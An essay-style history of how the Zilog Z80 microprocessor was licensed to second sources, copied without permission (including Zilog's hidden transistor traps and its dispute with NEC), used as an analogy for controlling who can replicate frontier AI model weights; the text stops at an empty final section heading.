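# Licensed and unlicensed copying of the Zilog Z80, and what it suggests about controlling who can replicate a frontier AI model

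## What it takes to copy a chip, and what it takes to copy an AI model

The Zilog Z80 is an 8-bit microprocessor that Zilog, a Silicon Valley start-up, launched in July 1976. It ran early home computers such as the Radio Shack TRS-80 and the portable Osborne 1, as well as printers, fax machines and satellites, and it stayed in production until 2024. Some other firms made the chip under licence from Zilog, while others in Japan, East Germany, Romania and the Soviet Union copied it without permission. The Z80 is therefore a useful case for studying whether the originator of a valuable technology can control who else reproduces it.

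Developers of the most capable AI models and the governments that regulate them now face that question. The comparison with the chip's history is an analogy that still has to be tested. Much depends on how copying works, which differs a good deal between a chip and a file of numbers.

### From layout to silicon

A microprocessor is a single piece of silicon that runs a computer program. It fetches an instruction from separate memory chips, carries it out (adding two numbers, say) and goes on to the next. An 8-bit microprocessor handles data in groups of eight binary digits. Before such chips existed, an engineer designing an electronic controller could wire together standard logic circuits or pay for a custom chip. With the microprocessor, according to the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Electronics Technology* (1983), the engineer could also buy a standard part and put the particular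 behaviour into software. Customers then spent their own money on programs written for one company's chip, which tied them to it.

Designers of the Z80's generation worked largely by hand. Zilog's founders, Federico Faggin and Ralph Ungermann, and their colleague Masatoshi Shima spent months of 80-hour weeks drawing circuits, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Chip Hall of Fame*. This kind of work produces a layout, which is a drawing several hundred times the size of the chip. It specifies the position of every connection and transistor (a tiny electrically controlled switch).

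The masks are made from the layout. Each is a patterned plate that carries one layer of the chip. The masks go to a fab, a factory that makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Workers there coat a wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shine light through a mask to project its pattern onto the coating, process the wafer according to that pattern, and repeat with the next mask. The most complex chips of 1983 took more than a dozen rounds of masking and forty or more processing steps in all. The order of work has not changed since, and imec's present-day guide, *How are microchips made?*, follows the same path from circuit diagram to layout to fab.

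Every chip that leaves the factory contains its complete layout. Ken Shirriff's *Reverse-engineering the Z-80* (2013) shows how much of that layout an outsider can read. Working from magnified images, Shirriff identified the chip's layers: regions of silicon treated to conduct electricity, strips of polysilicon lying across them, and metal wires on top. A transistor forms wherever a polysilicon strip crosses a treated region. By tracing five input lines through nine transistors, Shirriff worked out the exact logical function of one small circuit and identified it as part of the Z80's arithmetic unit. Anyone who bought a Z80, for about $25, had all of this circuitry and could inspect it under a microscope.

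To make a second chip, that buyer would still have to photograph the layers, turn the photographs back into masks, and find a fab able to work at the same tiny dimensions. The last requirement was the expensive one, since entering the chip business cost roughly $50 million by 1983, up from $5 million to $10 million in the early 1970s. Money alone was not enough, because engineers poorly understood much of the physics and chemistry involved and controlled it through accumulated experience, which is not visible on the chip.

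An inexperienced manufacturer gets a lower yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. If processing a wafer costs *W*, the wafer holds *m* chips and a fraction *y* of them work, each good chip costs *W* / (*m* × *y*). A new design might start with a yield below one per cent. Firms seldom sold a chip before its yield reached about 10 per cent, which could take a year of production, and mature products went well above 50 per cent. Moving from 10 to 50 per cent cuts the cost of each good chip by four fifths. *Electronics Technology* also gives a broader rule that costs fell by about 28 per cent with every doubling of total output. After ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase, a chip would cost less than 4 per cent of its original cost. A copier with perfect masks but an unpractised fab begins with costs near the top of that range.

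### Why an originator might invite a second maker

Some manufacturers received masks, or at least permission to make the chip, from the company that designed it. A second source is a manufacturer licensed to make and sell another company's chip. Buyers of complicated chips liked to have one, since a fire, a strike or a bankruptcy at a sole supplier could stop their production lines. Zilog had particular reason to reassure buyers because it was new and small, and it licensed the Z80 early.

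An originator may also license a competitor to convince customers that prices will stay low. *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (Farrell and Gallini, 1988) models a monopolist whose customers must spend money before they can use its product. Once they have spent it, the monopolist is free to raise its prices, and customers who foresee this may never adopt the product. A promise to keep prices low is hard to believe, but letting in a competitor later makes it believable. If customers' set-up costs are large, the monopolist can earn higher profits this way than if it had stayed alone. If they are small, it can typically do as well without the commitment. Software written for a particular microprocessor is one such set-up cost. An originator therefore wants to choose who makes its chip and on what terms, but it does not always want as few makers as possible.

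### Weights, training and running

In a study of how to protect frontier models, RAND (2024) defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced AI models at the time of its development. It contains a neural network, a very large arrangement of simple calculating units in which every connection has an adjustable strength, called a weight. The weights and the code to run them make up the model.

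Training sets a model's weights. A program feeds the network examples of text, images or sound, measures its errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them, over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first and most compute-intensive stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

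Running a model, called inference, doesn't change its weights. The chips use the weights to calculate an answer to each question. RAND estimated the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. At that rate, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of use. Both figures are old by the standards of the field, but the gap between them explains why someone might want finished weights rather than repeat the training.

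Most people who use a frontier model have hosted access, which means they send requests over a network while the weights stay on the provider's machines. Bengio and colleagues divide access more finely, into seven levels. These range from models that no outsider can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to weights that anyone can download. The most open level also includes the training data and code, with no restrictions on use. For copying, the important boundary is between using a model remotely and holding its weights, so "hosted access" here covers every level at which outsiders can use a model only remotely.

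A provider that hosts a model can monitor its use, limit requests, investigate abuse, cut off accounts, change the safeguards or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these powers and notes that the developer loses all of them over a downloaded copy. Whoever holds the copy can alter it, remove its safety mechanisms and pass it on without the developer's help or knowledge.

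Weights alone are not quite enough to run a model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counts a model as open-weight only if the developer also supplies the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), a full account of the network's architecture, and code sufficient to run it. According to RAND, someone who gets the weights by other means needs computing power and knowledge of the architecture. The architecture requirement is a weak barrier, since the architecture is a small amount of information that many employees need to know, and an outsider may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

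### Exact copies and functional copies

Making an exact copy of a chip means reproducing its masks, and for a model it means reproducing the weights. A functional copy is a new chip design or a new model that does the same job as the original.

The Z80 was itself partly a functional copy. To attract Intel's customers, Zilog designed it to run software already written for Intel's 8080 microprocessor, but drew new circuits and added features that the 8080 lacked. Functional copying of this kind overlaps with ordinary competition, and lawmakers have tended to treat it more leniently. The bill described in the House Judiciary Committee's *Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984* (1984) gave mask works ten years of protection but kept a right to reverse-engineer them.

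A functional copy of a model is another model with comparable abilities. Its maker can build it without access to the original's weights, either by training it from scratch, at roughly the original's cost, or by distillation, which means training it on the original's outputs.

Selling a chip gives away more than hosting a model does, but less than publishing the model's weights. The buyer of a chip can study the entire design but does not get the means to manufacture it. The customer of a hosted model sees only its answers. Someone who downloads the weights gets the design and can duplicate it, because computers routinely copy files.

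### The cost of a copy

A simple sum puts these differences in order:

*total cost = one-off cost of obtaining the design + number of copies × cost per copy + cost of running each copy*

The total cost is *T* = *D* + *N* × *c* + *N* × *r*, where *D* is the cost of obtaining the design, *N* is the number of copies in use, *c* is the cost of making one copy, and *r* is the cost of running one for as long as its owner uses it.

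| Term | A chip such as the Z80 | A frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the design (*D*) | Designing it, buying a licence, or photographing a chip and recreating its masks | Training it, obtaining the weights, or training an imitation |
| Making one copy (*c*) | Silicon, processing and a share of the fab, divided by the yield | Storing and sending a file |
| Running one copy (*r*) | A little electricity | Specialised chips and the power to run them, growing with use |

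A copier usually saves on the first term. The House Judiciary Committee reported that developing a single new chip could cost as much as $100 million, while a competitor could photograph it and duplicate the masks in several months for less than $50,000. Spread over a million chips, that is up to $100 each for the originator and less than five cents each for the copier. *At last, chips get copyright protection*, a 1985 article in *Physics Today*, gives similar figures of up to $50 million to develop a chip as complex as a new Intel memory chip and often less than $50,000 to duplicate it.

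These figures need some discounting before they apply to the Z80. The committee was making the case for a new law, and its $100 million was a ceiling. The Office of Technology Assessment's rule of thumb was much lower, at about $100 per logic gate. At that rate, hardware design for a microprocessor of 10,000 gates would cost around $1 million, and it would take perhaps ten person-years. The Z80 had some 8,500 transistors, and a gate usually takes several, so the rule implies a design cost well under $1 million, or less than a dollar per chip over a million chips. A copier of the Z80 saved money on design, but it still had to pay for every chip it made, and a poor yield could easily cancel the saving.

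With an AI model, the middle term nearly disappears. Anyone who has the weights can make more copies for almost nothing, so limiting copying means acting on the first term or the last. Copying also takes time as well as money. The lead time between an original's release and the first usable copy can be worth a great deal to the originator, even when a copy is certain to come.

Four kinds of control affect these costs, and each has been tried on both technologies. A licence grants permission on stated terms. It costs little to write, but it binds only those who accept it or whom a court can reach. During the Cold War, Western governments used export controls to keep chip-making equipment from communist countries, which raised the cost of every chip made there. Applied to the specialised chips used for AI, export controls raise the cost of training and running a model.

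Physical and digital security keeps others from obtaining a chip's masks or a model's weights. It protects a chip less than a hosted model, because anyone who buys the chip can examine its layout. Developers can also make it harder to imitate a product from what they have to reveal. Zilog hid transistors in the Z80 that behaved differently from how they looked, and providers of hosted models try to stop customers from collecting answers in bulk to train a rival model.

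## 1974–1977: Zilog licenses the Z80 to other manufacturers

Federico Faggin left Intel on 31 October 1974 with no product, no business plan and no fab. At Intel he had run a department of 80 people that designed most of the company's chips. Ralph Ungermann, a manager in that department, agreed to start a microprocessor company with him, and they supported themselves by consulting while they planned it. The fullest account of the next two years is Faggin's own, in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Federico Faggin* (2006). His recollections were recorded in 2004 and 2005, and other accounts contradict them on some points that matter for the licences.

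### Eleven people and half a million dollars

Faggin first planned a cheap single-chip controller, a small self-contained computer for running other equipment. Zilog had no fab, so it would have had to buy finished wafers from another manufacturer, and he expected to pay about twice what they would cost to make in-house. That would have doubled the cost of each good chip, and controller buyers were too sensitive to price for that to work. In December 1974 he turned to a more powerful processor that could sell for more, which he at first called the Super-80. IEEE Spectrum instead attributes the change to a controller market already full of good chips, which would also have meant slim profits.

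Faggin and Ungermann had told the trade paper *Electronic News* about their new company, and the resulting article attracted Exxon Enterprises, the oil company's technology investment arm. Exxon made a verbal commitment in April 1975, advanced Zilog $20,000 a month until the deal closed, and invested $500,000 in June. Zilog had few other potential investors. In Stanford University Libraries' *Interview with Federico Faggin* (1996), Faggin said the $500,000 was 5 per cent of all the venture capital invested in the United States that year.

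By March 1976 Zilog had eleven employees and had spent about $400,000 on the chip, its software and a development system (a computer on which customers could write and test their programs). Masatoshi Shima designed the circuits, and Faggin drew two thirds of the layout by hand. Ungermann and a colleague, Doug Broyles, wired up dozens of boards of standard logic chips that behaved like a Z80, so the programmers could start before the chip existed. The first chips arrived in January 1976 with a few logic errors, and corrected ones followed on 8 or 9 March.

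That spending fits the Office of Technology Assessment's rule of thumb for design costs. It was low partly because it did not include a factory.

### Why customers wanted another maker

A company that built a product around the Z80 had to write software for it. If Zilog failed, the company would lose its supply of chips and much of what it had spent on the software. Faggin did not believe large customers would take that risk with a start-up. "Second-sourcing was a necessity for us," he said at a 2007 panel of Zilog's founders (quoted in Lee 2024, *The CPU That Will Never Die*).

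Some invented figures show how much difference a second maker could make. Suppose a customer must spend $600,000 on software for a product that will earn $1 million if the chips keep coming and nothing if they stop. If the only supplier has an even chance of failing, the expected earnings are $500,000, and the customer stays away. Now add a second supplier with a 10 per cent chance of failing. If the two risks are independent, the chance of losing both suppliers is 5 per cent, the expected earnings rise to $950,000, and the customer goes ahead. (A recession that hit both suppliers at once would weaken the effect.)

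In Farrell and Gallini's model, by contrast, firms offer second sources because customers fear later price rises. Both fears arise because customers cannot recover what they have spent on software, and a second maker eases both. Established firms had to offer second sources too. According to The Chip Letter, customers required them from Intel when it launched its later 8086 processor, and Fujitsu, Mitsubishi, Harris and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) were among the firms that made the chip under licence.

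Faggin recalled that Exxon Enterprises took some persuading. He did not explain its reluctance, but an investor could reasonably object to giving a competitor Zilog's only product.

Zilog's early sales are consistent with customers having to commit to software before they bought chips in quantity. By Faggin's rough figures, revenue was about $1 million in 1976, mostly from development systems, then about $9 million in 1977 and $25 million in 1978. It is impossible to tell how much of that growth Zilog owed to having a second source, because the Z80 could also run existing 8080 software and appeared just as hobbyists and small firms were starting to build personal computers.

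### One layout for several fabs

Zilog could offer the chip to more than one manufacturer because Faggin had planned for that from the start. Each fab has its own design rules, such as the narrowest line it can reliably print and the smallest gap it can leave between two lines, and its transistors have their own electrical characteristics. A layout that works in one fab may therefore fail in another, and adapting it can mean redrawing much of the chip.

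In spring 1975, as the detailed design began, Faggin studied the manufacturing processes of Synertek, which he expected to make the wafers, and Mostek, a possible second source that let him see some of its process information. Both had production lines for depletion-load circuits, a newer type that needed an extra masking step but ran fast on a single 5-volt supply. Faggin wrote a compromise set of layout rules that both fabs could meet. He knew Intel's rules from his time there and was confident that the layout would work in Intel's fab as well.

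The compromise left generous margins, with the smallest features about six microns (six thousandths of a millimetre) wide and the chip about five millimetres on each side. Faggin accepted this because he did not yet know where Zilog would have the chip made, and getting it to work mattered more than making it small. The layout could be shrunk later, and when the Z80 moved to Mostek's fab, the six-micron features became five. On those figures, the chip's area fell by about 30 per cent, so each wafer could hold over 40 per cent more chips. Zilog shrank the layout again a year later for its own fab.

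A portable layout also helped Zilog bargain, since it could take the same drawings elsewhere if a manufacturer asked for too much. But a layout that tolerated differences between fabs would probably be easier for a copier to manufacture too.

### Bargaining with Synertek and Mostek

Bob Schreiner founded Synertek with money from four systems companies to build custom chips for other companies, according to the Computer History Museum's *Schreiner, Bob (Robert) oral history*. For the Z80, however, Synertek wanted second-source rights, which would have let it sell the chip for its own profit. Faggin refused. Synertek would have made the chip at cost while Zilog paid a mark-up on every wafer, and he feared that Zilog could never compete, even after it set up its own production lines.

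Mostek agreed to a period of exclusivity while Zilog prepared its own production lines. This seems to have meant that Mostek would at first make Z80s only for Zilog to sell. Mostek later received second-source rights and sold its version as the MK3880. Zilog had refused Synertek these rights, but it granted them to Mostek on a timetable that gave Zilog a chance to start manufacturing first.

Accounts of that timetable differ. Faggin recalled that Zilog had signed an agreement with Mostek and announced the company as a second source around the time of the chip's formal announcement in May 1976. Zilog's own fab was then eight months from producing a working chip. Lee places Mostek's go-ahead after Exxon had agreed to pay for the fab. Both could be right if the companies signed in the spring and Mostek's right to sell began later. The public promise of a second source would have reassured customers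 even before Mostek shipped a chip.

It is also unclear who made the first working chips. In the oral history, Faggin said that Zilog started with Synertek and that production moved to Mostek's fab "later on". According to accounts that draw on the 2007 panel, the arrangement with Synertek fell through at the start and Mostek delivered the samples of 9 March 1976. If Faggin's earlier version is correct, Synertek had the masks and a suitable fab before it had any right to sell the chip. The only obstacles to selling it anyway would have been Synertek's contract with Zilog and whatever legal protection the design had.

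Zilog eventually also licensed the Z80 to Synertek and to SGS, Faggin's former employer in Italy. SGS sold its version as the Z8400 and gave the Z80 a European source. Neither Faggin nor Lee dates these two agreements. If Zilog already had its own fab when it signed them, as seems likely for Synertek, it had less to fear from licensing than it did in 1975.

Sources give different dates for the Z80's launch. Zilog showed the chip informally at a local trade show in March 1976. Faggin put the formal announcement in May, while EEJournal puts it in July, when Lee says the Z80 went on sale. Zilog most likely announced the chip in May and began general sales in July. By then it had sold samples from its first fully working batch, including one to the computer maker Cromemco and others to the Japanese manufacturer NEC. The time a copier took is about four months longer if counted from the March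 samples instead of the July sale.

### Zilog builds its own fab

Zilog's original business plan did not include a fab. Once the Z80 worked, Faggin concluded that Zilog could not keep buying wafers from Mostek or Synertek, because it would be competing with its own suppliers, and he thought this would destroy the company. In May 1976 Exxon agreed to pay for a fab, and Zilog hired Len Perham, a process engineering manager at AMD, to build it.

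In June Zilog decided to construct a new building in Cupertino, California, and it moved in that October. It ran the first trial wafers in December and was producing working Z80s there by January 1977. Faggin recalled that the funding round that covered the new factory raised $6 million to $8 million at most. Entering the chip business in the early 1970s had cost a similar amount, $5 million to $10 million.

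Eight months was very quick for a company that had never manufactured anything. But Zilog had hired people who already knew how to make chips, so its speed does not show that chip-making was easy to learn. At least one other fab had also already made chips from the layout, so the engineers could attribute most failures to their own process rather than to the design. An assembly plant in Manila, which packaged the finished chips, followed in June 1977. By the end of that year Zilog could make the Z80 without outside help, and by late 1978 it employed more than a thousand people.

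However, Zilog still relied on a single investor, Exxon, and this later hurt the company. Other venture capitalists were interested in investing in 1976, but Exxon did not want them to, and Faggin gave in. Exxon later set out to compete with IBM. Faggin believed that IBM's management had ruled out Zilog's products for that reason, so IBM never considered Zilog's next processor, the Z8000, for its personal computer. A Computer History Museum panel on the Z8000 also discusses Exxon's stance and its effect on IBM's choice.

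### What the licences allowed

According to CPU Shack's *Zilog* (2010), any company could buy a licence to make the Z80 without paying royalties and do whatever it liked with the design. It reports that dozens of firms did so, and that other companies made more Z80s than Zilog did. This seems to conflict with Lee's figure of about 70 per cent of the market for Zilog, unless the two refer to different periods.

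The claim that any company could have a licence is wrong for 1975, when Faggin refused one to Synertek. He also remembered having misgivings about selling early samples to NEC, because he was sure that NEC would copy the chip. Zilog hid traps in the circuits to slow down copiers, but this doesn't show that it restricted licences, because a company that licensed to everyone would still want to slow down anyone who copied without paying. The claim may well be true of a later policy. Once its own fab was running, Zilog had more to gain from having the Z80 in as many products as possible, and Synertek did eventually get its licence.

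Faggin mentioned no fee of any kind, so his account neither supports nor contradicts CPU Shack on royalties. The form of payment matters because, in the cost formula *T* = *D* + *N* × *c* + *N* × *r*, a one-off fee adds to *D*, the cost of obtaining the design, while a royalty adds to *c*, the cost of each chip. With a royalty, Zilog would have earned money on every Z80 Mostek sold, and Mostek would have found it harder to undercut Zilog's price. After a one-off fee, Mostek would have owed Zilog nothing more, however many chips it made.

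Other manufacturers did change the design. Hitachi, for example, produced an extended version called the HD64180, which had built-in peripheral circuits and could address more memory. Zilog later became a second source for it, so Zilog sometimes profited from modified versions. But their existence doesn't establish that Mostek's or Synertek's contract gave a general right to modify the chip, because a manufacturer could have negotiated that right separately or gone ahead without it.

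Second sources did not all get the same technical help. NEC said that Intel had encouraged it to become a second source for the 8086. The Chip Letter points out that NEC nevertheless spent two years reverse-engineering the chip, when Intel could have supplied the designs. A manufacturer could evidently have permission to make a chip without being given the means to make it. Mostek got both for the Z80. Faggin described transferring the product to Mostek's fab, which would have required the layout or the masks, and he had fitted the layout to Mostek's process from the beginning. He did not describe what Zilog later supplied to Synertek or SGS.

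### What Zilog kept and what it gave up

The licences let Zilog decide which manufacturers to help and, for a time, when they could start selling. Control over timing probably mattered more, because Zilog was most vulnerable in 1976, when it had a successful chip but no fab, and Mostek's period of exclusivity covered at least part of that time.

In return, Zilog gave up some of its sales and most of its ability to reverse the decision to license. A licensee that had the masks and had learned to make the chip at a good yield could keep producing it whatever happened to Zilog. Customers wanted that assurance, and a licence that Zilog could cancel at will would have given them little of it.

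An originator could also lose track of how many competitors it had created. Rob Walker, who had worked at Intel and interviewed Faggin for Stanford University Libraries, recalled that Intel's 8080 ended up with twelve or fourteen suppliers. As Walker remembered it, National Semiconductor announced that it was licensing the chip to another manufacturer, Signetics, which upset Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore. Walker thought this was when Intel began serious efforts to protect its designs. Neither Faggin's account nor Lee's makes clear whether Zilog's contracts stopped licensees from doing the same with the Z80.

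A licensee such as Mostek could still expand its output only so fast, because each additional Z80 took up wafer space and fab time. The licences did not restrict companies that had not signed one, including NEC, which already had its samples.

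## 1976–1989: Unlicensed copies, hidden traps in the design, and Zilog's case against NEC

Federico Faggin told the Computer History Museum that he expected NEC to copy the Z80, but felt unable to refuse when the Japanese company bought some of the first working chips in 1976. In Tedium's (2024) version, one of Zilog's first customers worked for NEC without Zilog knowing. Faggin's account is first-hand, though he gave it almost thirty years later, and the two may describe separate purchases. Refusing would have achieved little, because Zilog had to sell its chip openly and NEC could have sent someone else to buy one.

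Zilog had prepared for copying before it sold anything. While Masatoshi Shima was correcting the logic errors in the first chips, Faggin asked him to add traps. A trap was a transistor that looked ordinary but behaved differently, so anyone who copied the visible layout would build a faulty chip. The samples NEC bought probably already contained the traps.

### How a trap worked

Each transistor on the Z80 has a gate, the strip of polysilicon that crosses the treated silicon. An ordinary transistor carries current only while its gate is at a high voltage, but a depletion-mode transistor carries current at any gate voltage. To make a depletion-mode transistor, the fab fires charged atoms into the silicon beneath the gate, a step called implantation. A mask determines which transistors receive the implant, but a copier can't see the implant on the finished chip.

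Designers of the time used depletion-mode transistors throughout their logic circuits, but normally only as the load, the transistor between the power supply and a circuit's output. The simplest such circuit, an inverter, turns a 1 (a high voltage) into a 0 (a low voltage) and a 0 into a 1. It has two transistors in a line between the power supply and ground, and its output comes from the point between them. The upper transistor is the load, which always lets a little current through. The lower one is ordinary, and the input controls its gate. When the input is 1, the lower transistor conducts more strongly than the load and pulls the output down to 0. When the input is 0, it switches off and the load pulls the output up to 1.

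In a trap, Zilog made the lower transistor depletion-mode too. It then conducted all the time, and the output stayed at 0.

| Input | Output of an ordinary inverter | Output with a depletion-mode lower transistor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Faggin did not describe the individual circuits, but in one possible design, the false inverter's output controls a second transistor that can connect one of the chip's data lines to ground. In a genuine Z80 the output is always 0, so the second transistor never switches on and the data line works normally. A copier who sees the same shapes in a photograph will build an ordinary inverter. In the copy, the output rises to 1 whenever the input is 0, which connects the data line to ground and wipes out whatever value it was carrying.

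The copier had to work out the implant mask without seeing it. They would naturally assume that loads were depletion-mode and all other transistors were ordinary, which was right for nearly all of the chip's about 8,500 transistors. A licensee that received Zilog's masks, as Mostek probably did, could look at the implant mask directly. The traps therefore slowed only those who had to work from the chip itself.

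Faggin thought the nastiest trap was one that began as Shima's mistake. A conditional jump sends a program to a different instruction if, say, the last result was zero. In the first version of the Z80, this could fail if certain other instructions had run some time before. Zilog's hardware model of the chip had not exposed the error, and Faggin said customers usually find faults of this kind, but Shima found this one himself. He corrected it by changing some of the circuit's transistors to depletion mode, which did not change how the layout looked. Someone who copied that layout perfectly would therefore reintroduce the error, and the copy could pass its tests, go on sale and fail in a customer's program.

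### Why the traps came in a sequence

Zilog graded the traps from obvious to subtle. The first blocked all communication with the chip's internal bus, the wires that carry data between its parts, and left a copy "deaf and mute", in Faggin's words. The copier could not test the rest of the chip and discover the next trap until it had found this one, changed its masks and made new wafers, which took about a month.

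If *k* is the number of extra production runs a copier needs and *t* is the time each run takes, the delay is roughly:

*delay* = *k* × *t*

If all nine faults are visible at once, the copier can correct them in a single run, so *k* is 1 and the delay is a month. If each fault hides the next, *k* is 9 and the delay is nine months. The true figure for the Z80 must have depended on the copier. A careful engineer might have found two traps in one run, but the conditional jump could have taken much longer than a month to diagnose.

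Faggin and Shima gave different figures for the number of traps and the delay they caused. Faggin remembered about nine traps and estimated that they gained Zilog nine months to a year. Shima put the number at six, and said that an NEC engineer later told him they had delayed NEC's work by six months. Faggin also recalled meeting an engineer at a Stanford summer course in about 1980 who had led National Semiconductor's project to copy the Z80. The engineer cursed him for the traps and said that finding them all had taken nine months, longer than the six Faggin had expected a good engineer to need.

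These estimates all reached the public through Faggin and Shima, who had reason to be proud of the traps, and the two that originated with copiers are second-hand. The estimates agree fairly well with the month per run, since six traps would add about six months and nine traps about nine. A delay of six months to a year seems reasonable, though nobody measured it.

National's experience is also informative because it did not simply reproduce Zilog's layout. It moved the design to CMOS, a different type of circuit that uses less power, so its engineers had to redraw the chip. They still hit the traps, because they had taken the logic from Zilog's circuits, and the false logic came with it. A company that worked only from the published list of instructions, and designed its own circuits to carry them out, would have avoided the traps altogether. (The nearest modern counterpart is to alter a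 hosted model's answers so that a rival trained on them learns faults.)

### What the delay was worth

According to Faggin, NEC's version came to market a year and a half after NEC bought its samples. That would be about September 1977 if NEC bought them in March 1976, or January 1978 if it bought them when general sales began in July. The market research firm Dataquest estimated in its *Semiconductor Industry Service 1984-1985 Newsletters* (1985) that NEC shipped none in 1977 and 30,000 in 1978, which fits only the later date. If the traps accounted for six to twelve of those eighteen months, NEC could have had a copy ready in six to twelve months without them.

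Dataquest believed that NEC introduced two versions of its chip in the United States. The first, which NEC had reverse-engineered, sold badly because it did not match Zilog's specifications, and NEC began to gain market share only after it changed the design. A trap that NEC missed in testing could have caused this kind of failure, but so could a difference in speed or voltage, and Dataquest did not mention traps. If a trap was responsible, the eighteen months understate how long NEC took to make a copy that customers would accept.

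Few Z80s sold during the months that Zilog gained. By Dataquest's estimates, all manufacturers shipped a total of 198,000 in 1976 and 1977, less than half of one per cent of all those shipped up to the end of 1983. The timing mattered more than the volume. Without the traps, NEC might have started selling its copy between January and July 1977, when Zilog's fab had only just begun to produce working chips. By the end of 1977, Zilog could manufacture and package the chip without outside help, and customers had begun to write software for it. Faggin said Zilog put traps in all its later products, so he evidently thought them worth the trouble.

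### Who had permission

Mostek had a licence from 1976, and Synertek and SGS received theirs later. NEC had no licence until it settled with Zilog in early 1984. The licensing status of other makers is less clear.

Faggin described National's chip as a copy, and a licensee should not have had to spend nine months looking for traps. Both facts are strong evidence that National worked without Zilog's help. They are weaker evidence that it had no permission, since NEC reverse-engineered the 8086 and said Intel had encouraged it to do so.

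*Zilog Introduces 32-bit Z80 to U.S* (Feigel, 1994) lists Sharp, Toshiba, SGS-Thomson, Texas Instruments and Goldstar as alternate sources of Z80-type processors, under a heading about licensees. It also says that Hitachi and Toshiba had supported the Z80 since the late 1970s. Neither statement establishes when any of these companies obtained a licence. Sharp, for instance, was selling Z80s by 1981, but it may have been licensed from the start or only years later. Hitachi must have reached some agreement with Zilog by 1987, when Zilog announced its own version of a Hitachi chip. Rohm also made Z80s, but it is unknown whether it had a licence.

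### How many Z80s each company made

Dataquest's estimates, in thousands of chips, show how far output moved away from Zilog. The last column gives Zilog's share of the total.

| Year | Zilog | NEC | Mostek | SGS | Sharp | Total | Zilog's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 5 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 28% |
| 1977 | 95 | 0 | 85 | 0 | 0 | 180 | 53% |
| 1978 | 550 | 30 | 260 | 0 | 0 | 840 | 65% |
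| 1979 | 1,270 | 260 | 515 | 80 | 0 | 2,125 | 60% |
| 1980 | 2,750 | 530 | 1,270 | 185 | 0 | 4,735 | 58% |
| 1981 | 4,075 | 1,525 | 1,260 | 690 | 140 | 7,690 | 53% |
| 1982 | 4,300 | 3,900 | 1,650 | 970 | 400 | 11,220 | 38% |
| 1983 | 7,390 | 7,210 | 6,525 | 2,944 | 2,300 | 26,369 | 28% |
| All years | 20,435 | 13,455 | 11,578 | 4,869 | 2,840 | 53,177 | 38% |

Zilog's founders remembered holding 60 to 70 per cent of the market. On these figures, Zilog's share was in that range in 1978 and just below it in 1979. It never reached 70 per cent, and by 1983 Zilog made little more than a quarter of all Z80s. CPU Shack is also right that other companies together made more Z80s than Zilog did, at least over the eight years as a whole.

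Dataquest estimated that Mostek shipped more Z80s than Zilog in 1976, when the period of exclusivity in Mostek's licence was supposed to protect Zilog. Either that period was very short or Dataquest counted some of the chips that Mostek made for Zilog to sell as Mostek's own shipments.

Unlicensed chips were a minority of the Z80s in the table. NEC, the only maker known to have lacked a licence, made 25 per cent of the total. If Sharp had none either, the unlicensed share rises to 31 per cent. Zilog, Mostek and SGS made the remaining 36.9 million chips.

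Dataquest left out several manufacturers, including National, Toshiba and the factories of the Soviet bloc, and some of them certainly made unlicensed copies. But even if Sharp's chips are counted as unlicensed, these other makers would have needed to produce more than 20 million unlicensed Z80s by the end of 1983 for unlicensed chips to outnumber licensed ones. That is very unlikely, because it is about as many as Zilog itself had made. NEC, the largest known unlicensed producer, had a licence from 1984, so its chips count as licensed from then on.

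Zilog's output rose every year, even as more companies made the Z80. The Z80 was the best-selling 8-bit microprocessor, with 39 per cent of shipments in the last quarter of 1983, against 17 per cent for Intel's 8085. Second sources and unlicensed copies probably both helped its sales by making the chip cheaper and easier to obtain, though nobody knows how many customers would have chosen it anyway.

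### Zilog takes NEC to court

In 1982, Zilog's output grew by only 225,000 chips, or about 6 per cent, while NEC's grew by nearly 2.4 million. NEC accounted for two thirds of the whole market's growth that year. In June 1983, Zilog started legal action against NEC.

Zilog first asked the US International Trade Commission to block imports of NEC's chip, the µPD780. It accused NEC and two of its American subsidiaries of unfair competition, of infringing its patents, trademarks and copyrights, and of falsely claiming a connection with Zilog. In a separate suit in federal court in San Francisco, Zilog demanded damages of $10 million, according to Dataquest, or $40 million, according to Tech Monitor. Dataquest was writing less than a year after the filing, so its figure is more likely to be the original one, and Zilog may have raised its demand later.

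Zilog said that it had spent $6.5 million to "develop and perfect" the Z80, and that NEC could undercut its prices because it had no development costs. By Faggin's account, however, Zilog had spent only about $400,000 by the time the chip worked. The larger figure may include years of later improvements, but Zilog was also seeking damages and so had reason to give a high figure. NEC did have development costs, since by Zilog's own account the traps had made it spend months on extra production runs.

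Zilog's losses are equally hard to estimate. The company said NEC had cost it millions of dollars in sales and profits, which is plausible for 1982, when Zilog's output barely grew. But chips were scarce in 1983, and by early 1984 customers were waiting 20 to 40 weeks for most microprocessors, so some of NEC's customers in that period could not have bought from Zilog instead.

NEC countered that Zilog had knowingly infringed several NEC patents in the Z80, two other processors and a memory chip, costing NEC more than $29 million. It also argued that Zilog's Z80 patents were invalid because Zilog had used improper procedures to get them, and that Zilog had waited five years to enforce them. Zilog answered that NEC had at first made the chip only for its own use in Japan, that recent changes in copyright law had improved Zilog's chances, and that it had already tried to settle.

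One Dataquest ranking of chip makers for 1983 puts NEC first, with sales of $786 million, and Zilog 23rd, with $70 million. NEC's counterclaim was worth about 40 per cent of Zilog's annual sales. Exxon backed Zilog, but Zilog still stood to lose much more than NEC if both sides won.

### The settlement and Zilog's attempt to undo it

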